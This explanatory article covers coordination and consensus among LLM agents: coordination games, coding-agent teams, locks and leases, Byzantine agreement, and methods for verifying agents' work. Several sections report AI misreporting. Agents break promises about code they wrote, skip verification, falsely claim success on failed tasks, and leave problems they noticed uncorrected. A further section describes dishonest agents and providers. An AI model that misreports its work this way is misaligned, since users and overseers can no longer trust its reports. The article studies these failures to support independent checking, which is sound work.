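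*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem more systematically with about 53,000 short games. In each game, copies of one model each made a single choice at the same time. They could not exchange messages and knew only that the others were the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for matching a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the two-task example above, that equilibrium is for both agents to toss a coin.

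Many models did well when they had to choose the same action, but several of the small open-weight models scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. Players could answer with probabilities, so these models would have scored 0 by giving each action a 50% probability. If different choices earn 1 point and identical choices earn none, a score of −0.5 means choosing differently only a quarter of the time.

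Larger models can do much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on the games that reward players for choosing differently. Sinishaw and colleagues write that nothing in these games distinguished the players, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the copies saw those labels, they could have used them to choose different options, for example by giving Player 1 the first option.

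Most scores fell below 0 when two teams of two or three agents had three actions to choose from. Only open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters played these team games, because the larger ones cost too much to run, so the results don't show how groups of frontier models would do.

Knowing that its partner is a copy can help an agent, which can then predict the partner by working out what it would do itself. That advantage disappears between agents from different developers. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that frontier models struggle to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple settings. They attribute this mainly to the models' poor grasp of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes.

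### Coding agents as teammates

Software projects test both how agents divide work and how well they fit the parts together. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the fraction of proposed changes (pull requests) that ended up in the shared code fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, with more weight given to files the agent wrote more of. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 18%. Scores were very low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files, and higher for Sonnet 5. Keeping to separate files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too, but if the files have to work together, it only postpones the difficulty of getting them to do so.

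Anthropic doesn't explain why naming a chief executive or prescribing team roles did so little for the games. One likely reason is that the chief executive was another copy of the same model, so it was probably just as poor at judging games. Another is that telling agents to take its assignments did nothing to resolve conflicting changes. A leader might have improved merging without improving the games, but the published merge rates are averages over all three kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether it did.

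*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 smaller tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to a shared codebase and could see only its own instructions. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

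Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that implemented both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline is unavoidable if every feature has to work. If each agent independently did its part right 83% of the time, the success rates would be 69%, 57% and 47%. The actual decline was steeper, so adding agents seems to have made each agent's part harder.

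The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which made no significant difference to success but did reduce merge conflicts. Runs that began with a plan in the first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But agents that had agreed on who would edit which lines sometimes never discussed what the code should do. In one case, two agents' edits fitted together perfectly but used incompatible parameter values.

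Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it didn't know. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, such as saying it had added a check that wasn't there. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

These pairs had a harder job than most real teams, because neither agent could check the other's code to see whether a promise had been kept. The models also date from 2025, but *AsynCodeBench*, published in September 2026, found a persistent gap between how well agents code alone and how well they code together. It also found that a successful final result can hide unresolved coordination failures.

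### Claims, locks and leases

Some shared work needs no coordination. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, cites the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which states that a program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information never forces it to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Agents can therefore add bugs to a shared list without coordinating, since a late report doesn't make the earlier ones wrong. They do need to coordinate to reliably conclude that nobody is working on a bug, because one new message can make that conclusion false.

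For such cases, the simplest tool is a claim, a public record that an agent has taken a task. Mao and colleagues use claims in their task queue. An agent must check that a task is free and claim it in a single step, or two agents may both see that it is free before either claims it. Claims also break ties between identical agents, because one claim always arrives first.

A lock gives one agent the exclusive right to change something, such as a file. Locks prevent overwriting, but they make other agents wait, and two agents can get stuck if each holds a file that the other needs. Agents can prevent this by all locking files in the same order, such as alphabetically.

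If an agent crashes while holding a lock on a file, no other agent can use that file. A lease solves this because it is a lock that expires after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless the agent renews it. But a language-model agent may spend fifteen minutes on a test and then save its changes without noticing that another agent now has the lease. The usual fix is to number the leases and have the repository reject changes that come with an old number.

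*CoAct* applies a similar idea to actions. Its agents can search, read and calculate freely, and they post what they find in a shared memory. Before taking any action that changes something outside the system, they must stop and choose it together. For example, three agents handling a customer's complaint can each look up the order and the refund rules separately, but they must agree on a refund before one of them issues it, so that the customer isn't refunded three times.

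In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that change data, the method did better than a single agent, parallel agents without communication, and agents that chatted freely. It also used tokens more efficiently than free discussion. However, adding agents or using a more capable model didn't always improve the results. Joint decisions make every agent wait for the slowest one, so they suit refunds better than the hundreds of small edits in a coding project.

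None of these tools would have helped the CooperBench pair with the incompatible parameters, since a lock controls who edits a file, not whether their edits work together. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send each other the exact definitions of the functions they are about to write, and test the combined code before reporting that they are done. In the runs that succeeded, agents named the lines they would edit, or offered two complete plans to choose from, and waited for the other agent to confirm.

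## Can a group of agents reach agreement?

Agents that must approve a refund together, or follow one plan, need to reach the same decision. A simple vote doesn't guarantee this, because a dishonest agent can tell one agent that it votes yes and another that it votes no. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by lying in this way. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree whether to attack a city while some of them are traitors.

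### Three agents and one liar

Suppose agent X tells agents Y and Z whether to release a new version of a program. All honest agents must do the same thing, and if X is honest, they must do what X said. Y and Z check with each other what X told them. Now consider two situations:

- Z is the liar. X tells both agents to release, but Z tells Y that X said to hold.
- X is the liar. X tells Y to release and Z to hold, and Z truthfully tells Y that X said to hold.

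In both situations, Y receives "release" from X and a report of "hold" from Z, so it has to act the same way in both. In the first, X is honest, so Y must release. But when X is the liar, Z receives "hold" from X and a report of "release" from Y. Z would receive the same messages if X were honest and Y were lying, so it must hold. Y releases and Z holds, so the honest agents disagree. More messages don't help if the liar keeps its story consistent.

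Y and Z could always agree by ignoring X and holding every time. But that would violate validity, which requires a decision the rules allow, whenever an honest X told them to release. They could also avoid every wrong decision by waiting for proof of who lied, but if the proof never came, they would violate liveness, which requires the group to eventually decide.

A fourth agent, W, solves the problem. Y, Z and W each pass on what X told them, and each follows the majority of the three values it then has. If W lies, Y and Z still have two true values against one false one. If X lies, the other three all have the same three values, so they make the same decision, with an agreed default in case there is no majority. In general, if every agent can message every other, N agents can be sure of agreeing despite B Byzantine agents only if

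N ≥ 3B + 1

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars, and a hundred can tolerate 33. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) notes that exact agreement with up to B liars also takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages, so tolerating 33 liars takes at least 34 rounds. With ten agents and three possible liars, the original algorithm needs 3,609 messages to spread one agent's value, though later algorithms need far fewer.

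Sparse networks tolerate fewer liars. The number of liars, B, must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. Removing two agents can cut a ring in two, so a ring can't tolerate even one liar, however many agents it has.

Digital signatures make the problem easier. If X signs its orders, Z can't misreport them, and if X sends Y and Z different orders, they can prove it. With signatures, 2B + 1 participants are enough, according to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport).

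### Agreeing on a number

The 3B + 1 bound determines when a suitable algorithm exists, but language-model agents that have only a prompt telling them to agree may do much worse. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests this with a game in which each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number, gives a reason, reads the others' proposals and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents have the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits from a particular number winning.

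Of 600 runs without any liars, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one liar greatly reduced the success rate. The liars damaged liveness far more than validity, because the honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

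The game's design probably made stalling more likely. With four liars among twelve agents, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round to reach the required two-thirds. The prompt that warned of liars also gave conflicting instructions about whether all agents had to propose the same number to win, or only the honest ones. An agent that took the rule to include everyone would keep waiting for the liars to join in.

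The liars, however, had less power than the theory allows, because each had to send the same message to everyone. They couldn't tell different agents different things, as X did with Y and Z. Without liars, a few lines of code would be enough to reach agreement every time, for example by having each agent announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest.

### Do stronger models agree more reliably?

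Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters are small by the standards of 2026, and stronger models do better. On the small networks that Grötschla and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always agreed on 0 or 1. That task was also easier, because either value was acceptable and the agents didn't have to judge when to stop.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave a harder task to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from earlier in the year. Groups of 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other colour and nothing otherwise. Half preferred each colour, and agents could see only their neighbours' choices. The groups agreed in 129 of 180 games, or 71%, but success depended heavily on the network:

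| Games with agreement, out of 30 | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 28 | 30 |
| Clusters with many shortcuts between them | 23 | 30 |
| Nine groups of four, joined in a ring | 0 | 18 |

The agents usually followed the majority of their neighbours, which works badly in the third network. Once all four agents in a group have chosen red, each sees more red than blue, even if it is linked to a blue group. Messages helped because agents could report what was happening outside their own group.

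Six open-weight models from 2024 agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games, across a wider set of conditions. Size alone didn't explain which of them failed. When every message went to the whole network, groups running the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 agreed in all 30 games, while groups running the 72-billion version never agreed, and their agents seldom gave up their preferred colour. Letting agents send private messages cut another model's success from 28 games to 13. Jones and colleagues included no liars in these games, so the results don't show how well a frontier model copes with Byzantine agents.

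De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how large a group can get before agreement breaks down. Their agents chose between two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and could change its own. Let m be the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picked the first option was close to

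½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, it chooses at random. At β = 3, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 77% of the time, and an agent that sees everyone agree still picks the other option about 0.25% of the time. On average, that is 0.1 dissenters in a group of 50 but 2.5 in a group of 1,000, so the larger group is hardly ever unanimous. Agreement is likely only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size.

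For most models, β also fell as groups grew. The largest group that could agree in a reasonable time had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000 agents. These are old models, so the limits for current ones may be much higher. But each agent in the experiment saw a complete, truthful list of everyone's choices, which agents in a large group may not have.

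### Adding a classical algorithm

Anand and Pappas tested whether methods from the older theory could help agents running a weak model agree. Fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, while a varying number of liars tried to prevent agreement. The 3B + 1 condition holds here for up to seven liars. Yet in one set of tests, with ten runs for each number of liars, the agents agreed in 70% of runs with no liars, 10% with two and 30% with four. Giving them more rounds didn't reliably help.

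This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that some algorithm works. Anand and Pappas then added part of such an algorithm. Ordinary code removed the B lowest and B highest proposals before an agent saw the rest. With this filter, the agents agreed every time with two or four liars in the same set of runs. The filter doesn't require an exact count of the liars. When it removed six values from each end, the agents agreed in all ten runs each with zero, two and four liars, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without the filter.

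The filter helps even when no agent lies, because it also narrows the range of numbers the agents can choose from, which makes agreement easier.

The filter kept working beyond seven liars, but these liars were easy to defeat because they pushed towards 0 or 50, the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar could avoid the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The liars also sent everyone the same number each round, as in the earlier game, so the experiment never tested the kind of lie that leads to the 3B + 1 bound.

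The full classical algorithm also specifies how an agent combines the remaining numbers, usually by taking some form of average. In this experiment, the language model decided how to combine them, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how far models depart from averaging. In 73,080 exchanges, agents running eight models with up to 9 billion parameters gave their confidence in a claim, heard another agent's and revised their own. An agent that averaged would move from 40% to somewhere between 40% and 60% after hearing 60%. Sometimes the agents moved away instead, for example to 35%, and sometimes they went past the other agent's figure.

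If agents can leave the range of opinions they have heard, the gap between the most extreme opinions can grow, and talking longer may not bring the group together. In simulations based on these measurements, the shape of the network explained almost none of the outcome. Jones and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results may be compatible, because agents that follow the majority can get stuck in local clusters, while a model's tendency to drift in one direction affects agents throughout the network. Dhayalkar's title is too broad for a study of small models. It would be safer if the models only proposed the starting numbers and code calculated the final one.

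### When an agreement doesn't last

Agents can easily agree on a number when any number will do. When they are solving a problem, they also exchange reasons, and a good reason should change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents work on a mathematics problem. In one round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, the first finds its mistake and changes its answer to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

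The Aegean system waits until enough agents have given the same answer for several rounds in a row. On school maths problems, with three agents, two of which had to agree, it got 85% right when it required one round of agreement and about 98% when it required two. Requiring four rounds took about twice as long as requiring one and was no more accurate than requiring two.

Two matching rounds don't guarantee a third, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Ruan and colleagues prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls, but only by assuming that an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best answer it has read. That isn't always true in their own experiments. On competition maths problems, a weaker model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54% when it read the work of a stronger model that was right 70% of the time. The weaker model still got many problems wrong after reading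 a correct answer.

Aegean also depends on a leader that collects the answers and sends them out again. The other agents can elect a new leader if it crashes, but the design assumes that no agent lies. Even with honest agents, it is hard to know how long to wait for an answer. On the competition problems, the fastest model in a group took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 371. With a short deadline, a slow agent would look like a failed one. Aegean partly avoids this problem by going ahead as soon as enough agents agree and cancelling the rest of the work.

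### Why not use ordinary consensus software?

Databases have long used algorithms such as Paxos and Raft to make several machines, each holding a copy of the same data, agree. These algorithms ensure that all the machines apply the same commands in the same order, even if some of them crash. Once a command is committed, it stays committed.

Such software is also getting cheaper to design. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a library of known techniques and proof-checking tools. The agent produced a new protocol in about 24 hours for about $199. The protocol responded faster on average than the best existing ones when the work included writing data. A proof checked in Lean shows that the design is safe, but not that it always makes progress. The researchers stress that experts still had to build the tools and steer the work.

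This software could easily win the number game. Each agent would submit its starting number, the software would put the numbers in order, and every agent would adopt the first. Ruan and colleagues argue that Paxos and Raft don't suit language models, because these protocols are designed for deterministic machines, whereas agents keep revising their answers. That is a good reason not to use them to judge when a discussion is over, but they can still record a decision once the agents have made it. An agent that later changes its answer then has to propose a new decision. If some of the machines might send false messages, a Byzantine version such as PBFT can tolerate B such machines out of 3B + 1.

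A harder problem is telling whether two plans are the same. Suppose ten agents each vote for a plan. Three vote for "restart the server, then clear the cache", three for "clear the cache after restarting the server", and four for "replace the server". Software that compares only the wording would count three different plans, and replacing the server would win, although six agents wanted a restart. A language model could merge the duplicates before the vote, but other agents might disagree with its judgement, so the group would also have to agree on which plans count as the same.

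Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify agreement on meaning. Their agents judge whether evidence supports a claim and explain why. The system turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between explanations. It accepted explanations within 37 degrees of a central one. But honest agents worded their reasons so differently that one in ten was more than 57 degrees from the centre of the honest group. Explanations that the researchers had deliberately corrupted were typically 33 to 49 degrees from that centre, so many of them were closer to it than some honest ones.

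Making agents use a stricter format reduced the variation among honest explanations about twentyfold. Corrupted explanations stayed as far from the honest ones as before, so the two could be told apart. The server plans could similarly be written as a list of permitted actions in a fixed order instead of a sentence. As with other structured messages, someone has to know in advance which actions the agents will need.

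Xu and colleagues also found that their own system could certify the wrong verdict. Of eight honest agents, five judged the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Two liars sided with the three, creating a tie, which the published tie-breaking rule settled as "support". Two liars among ten agents is well within the 3B + 1 bound, and every signature was valid. The researchers changed the system to stop without a decision when there is a tie, which gives up some liveness to protect validity. We can be certain that liars haven't changed the result only if the winning verdict leads by more than the number of liars.

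Even if every agent votes honestly for the same text, the plan may be a bad one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent needs to free disk space and finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It misunderstands the name and proposes deleting the contents, which are the only backups that could restore the database. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, so Paxos, Raft or PBFT would carry it out on every machine. Lamport and colleagues recognised this problem in 1982. They wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they found "bad plan" too hard to define and settled for a robust way of combining the generals' opinions.

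Counting votes is also less reassuring when the voters are copies of one model. Suppose ten agents each approve a dangerous command 10% of the time. Four or more will approve the same dangerous command about 1.3% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but all ten will approve it 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The 3B + 1 bound still holds, but all ten agents can become faulty at once.

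In a design proposed by He and Yu, a panel of agents reviews each command before the software carries it out. The agents use different models and have different roles, and some can veto a command. In tests on simulated changes to computer systems, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. These figures exclude ambiguous cases, where the panel would have the most trouble deciding what is safe.

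## How can one agent check another agent's work?

Having a panel vote, as with dangerous commands, is one of the weaker ways to check an agent's work. The table ranks five methods by how much passing each check establishes about the work.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Cost compared with the work | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions | From a fraction to many times as much | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
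| Tests | The result is right in the cases tried | Usually small | Cases nobody tried |
| Re-running the work | A second attempt gives the same result | About the same again | Mistakes that both attempts make |
| Review by a second agent | The reviewer found no serious fault | A fraction, unless the reviewer investigates | Omissions and plausible errors |
| Vote | Most voters chose this answer | N times as much if all N voters do the work | Mistakes that voters share |

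### Machine-checked proofs

To check a proof in Lean, an agent writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language. It then writes the argument in enough detail that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. The kernel needs no mathematical judgement, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof.

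OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found it, then took 17 hours to formalise and check it, which added 19% to the elapsed time. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing those 17 hours took, so the increase in computing may have been quite different from 19%. Until very recently, this work was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026).

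Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. If an agent defined a smooth fluid wrongly, Lean could accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. An agent could also add the conclusion as an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

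Most work can't be checked by proving a theorem. For example, one agent might read forty papers and conclude that a drug works, and another might recommend a database for a new product. Neither conclusion follows from definitions, so other agents have to rely on weaker checks.

### Tests, and false reports of success

To test a result, someone writes down inputs and their expected outputs, and a program compares these outputs with the actual ones. For the drug summary, software can check whether each cited paper exists and contains the quoted words, but not whether the summary is fair. For the database, an agent can build a small version and measure its speed, but this won't show whether the choice will suit the product in three years.

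An agent that writes code is a poor choice to write the only tests for it. If the agent reads "3/4" as 3 April when the customer means 4 March, its tests will probably contain the same mistake.

Agents also skip checks. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, 86% of Grok 4's attempts to diagnose faults ended with code edits that it never verified. Other agents report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer service. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%.

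Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. The figure was 3% for failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The tasks also differ in other ways, but it seems wise for whoever accepts the work to run the tests or look at the records directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

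### Doing the work again

A second agent can repeat the job from the original instructions without seeing the first agent's result. Software or a third agent then compares the two results. This suits jobs with a definite answer, such as adding up a company's accounts. It is less useful for a summary of forty papers, because two good summaries will differ, but repeating the literature search could show that the first agent missed important papers.

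When two agents give the same answer, the chance that it is right depends on how their errors are distributed. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other, and its errors are spread evenly over the same ten wrong answers. Both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 99.4% of the time.

Models often give the same wrong answer, however, so two agents can agree and both be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, then an answer they agree on is right only about 89% of the time.

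### Review by a second agent

A reviewer gets the instructions, the result and ideally the evidence, looks for faults, and accepts the work or sends it back. Reading usually takes less effort than writing, but if the result draws on forty papers, a reviewer who opens them all repeats much of the original work.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports on 522 sessions in which critic agents reviewed other agents' code, charts and final output. Of these sessions, 392 needed corrections. The critics of code and charts dealt with 344, the critic of the final output caught 7 more, and users found the faults in the remaining 41. The paper gives the miss rate as 7.9%, which is 41 of all 522 sessions. As a share of the 392 sessions with known faults, it is 10.5%. Neither figure includes faults that users also missed.

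The last critic caught only 7 (15%) of the 48 faulty sessions that the other critics had missed, so a second layer of review may add much less than the first. Many of the remaining faults were hard for any critic to see because they depended on wishes the user hadn't stated or on specialist knowledge the critics lacked. The paper also couldn't measure how often critics demanded changes to work that was already correct.

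Research is harder to review. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. The models may also have found real weaknesses that the human reviewers missed, but the main measure didn't count these.

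An agent may also find a fault without fixing it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited 800 analyses of agents' attempts at research tasks. The most common failure, in 82.5% of them, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which the agent recognised a problem and didn't correct it. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to hold back a result until someone deals with the reviewer's objections.

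### The arithmetic of voting

If each of N agents is right with probability p, independently of the others, and N is odd, the chance that a majority is right is

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N. With p = 70% and three agents, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, which adds up to 78.4%. Eleven agents reach about 92%, at eleven times the cost of one.

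Now suppose that on half the questions all eleven agents are right or wrong together. On those questions the vote is no more accurate than a single agent, so overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 81%. No number of extra voters can raise it above 85%.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority vote of eleven independent agents is correct only 25% of the time.

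### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Choosing voters from different developers should make their errors less alike, but the errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several large sets of results and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may raise accuracy but make the voters less independent.

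*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two developers all failed the same 6 of 46 hard science questions. The models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so weighting votes by confidence wouldn't necessarily help. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate of shared failure.

A vote among fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions on Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the gap to correlated errors, but a plain vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the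 time.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a more careful measure. Each model answers a question several times, and software pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer, divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer five times. The first picks wrong option B three times and the second picks it four times, and their other answers are right. Of the 25 pairs, 12 share the wrong answer and 2 contain only right answers, so the score is 12/23, or 52%.

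Nearly every model tends to choose certain wrong options, so the paper compares each score with what other models' answers would predict. This helps show whether two models are unusually alike. The distinction doesn't matter for a vote, because the majority is wrong whether the models share an unusual error or a common one.

### Does debate beat a plain vote?

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. This takes more computation than voting straight away. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers, and found that voting accounts for most of the gain. A single agent running a small Qwen model averaged 72.1% on seven benchmarks, and a vote without discussion averaged 76.9%.

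*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of debate between agents. In the first, by Choi and colleagues, the more neighbours give an answer, the more an agent shifts its belief towards it. If right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, support for the right one stays the same on average. For example, support of 60% is as likely to rise to 80% as to fall to 40%. In the second theory, by Hu and colleagues, agents infer an underlying concept from one another's answers, and debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The theories are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the first assumes equal persuasiveness, which no longer holds if good reasons persuade better than bad ones.

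Debate between agents can correct errors or spread them, depending on the group. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of three agents running Llama 3.3 70B, with one or two of the agents given false information. On ethics questions, debate lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 67.5% when one agent was misinformed. When two were misinformed, it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 56.1%. In both cases, the minority probably persuaded some of the majority. On a common-sense test, debate didn't help in either case.

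Better-designed debates sometimes score slightly higher than a vote. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 52.53% for independent voters. On the common 198-question version of that test, the difference is three questions.

Discussion can also break up a majority. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of ordinary debate. When agents had to give a named ground for each claim, the share stayed at 0.4%.

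When all agents have the same evidence, a sensible default is to have them answer independently and then vote. Discussion is more useful when agents hold different facts, as in the choice of a shelter, because they can't share those facts through a vote alone.

### The report of wrong answers in 75% of debates

In November, VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reported that 75% of debates among five-agent teams had ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. The article is sponsored content from Outshift, a Cisco unit that has released tools to address such failures. It does not identify the models or tasks, give the number of debates, or cite a paper for the figure. It links to a Berkeley study, but that study is about why agent systems fail in general.

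The article also doesn't give the agents' accuracy before they debated. If single agents would have failed 75% of the questions anyway, the debates did no harm.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 cases in which agents disagreed at the start. In 469 of these cases (23.9%), the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. The paper proposes that software calculate which answers are still plausible and accept the group's choice only if exactly one remains. On engineering questions, this stopped 88% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also 41% of the correct ones.

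*The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) included the controls needed to test whether debate itself makes answers worse. Teams of ten copies of a small model debated hard questions for three rounds. In one control, agents revised their answers alone, and in another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Revising alone worked better than debating.

Agents sometimes agree with their peers without good reason. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated a wrong answer to a small Qwen model, which gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failed debates as in successful ones. Letting agents retrieve evidence made it less common, but changing the team's size, roles or hierarchy made no significant difference.

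### Did a remote agent run what it claims?

A provider can charge for a large model, run a smaller one and keep the difference, and a client may not notice from a few answers. So the client needs to check the computation as well as the answer.

One method is refereed re-execution, in which two providers run the same computation. If their results differ, a referee compares fingerprints of their intermediate states, halving the disputed range each time until it finds the first step where they diverge. This search takes about twenty comparisons for a computation of a million steps. The referee then runs only that step.

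The client pays two providers for the same work and needs at least one of them to be honest. Their machines must also produce exactly the same numbers. Graphics processors don't guarantee this, because adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The providers therefore have to fix the order of operations, which can slow them down.

Hardware attestation requires much less computation. A processor with a secret key from its manufacturer signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the client checks the signature. In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chips, typical language-model queries slowed by less than 7%. But the client has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access, such as a dishonest provider, extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server systems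 with less than $1,000 of equipment.

A cryptographic proof avoids both kinds of trust. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, runs the model and produces a short proof that the output came from those weights and the client's input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the run, but producing it is slow. The zkLLM system, from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, whereas a single pass through such a model normally takes less than a second. Newer systems are faster, but frontier models are much larger, so proving every answer is still impractical for most uses.

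All three methods can show that the right model wrote the drug summary. They can't show that the summary is right.

### Who checks the checker?

Adding a third agent to check the second doesn't solve the problem if all three can make the same mistake. That also applies to an arbiter like the one that ruled on bug reports in Anthropic's 45-agent search. The chain of checks has to end with something other than a model's opinion, such as Lean's kernel, the airline's reservation system or a person who reads the original papers.

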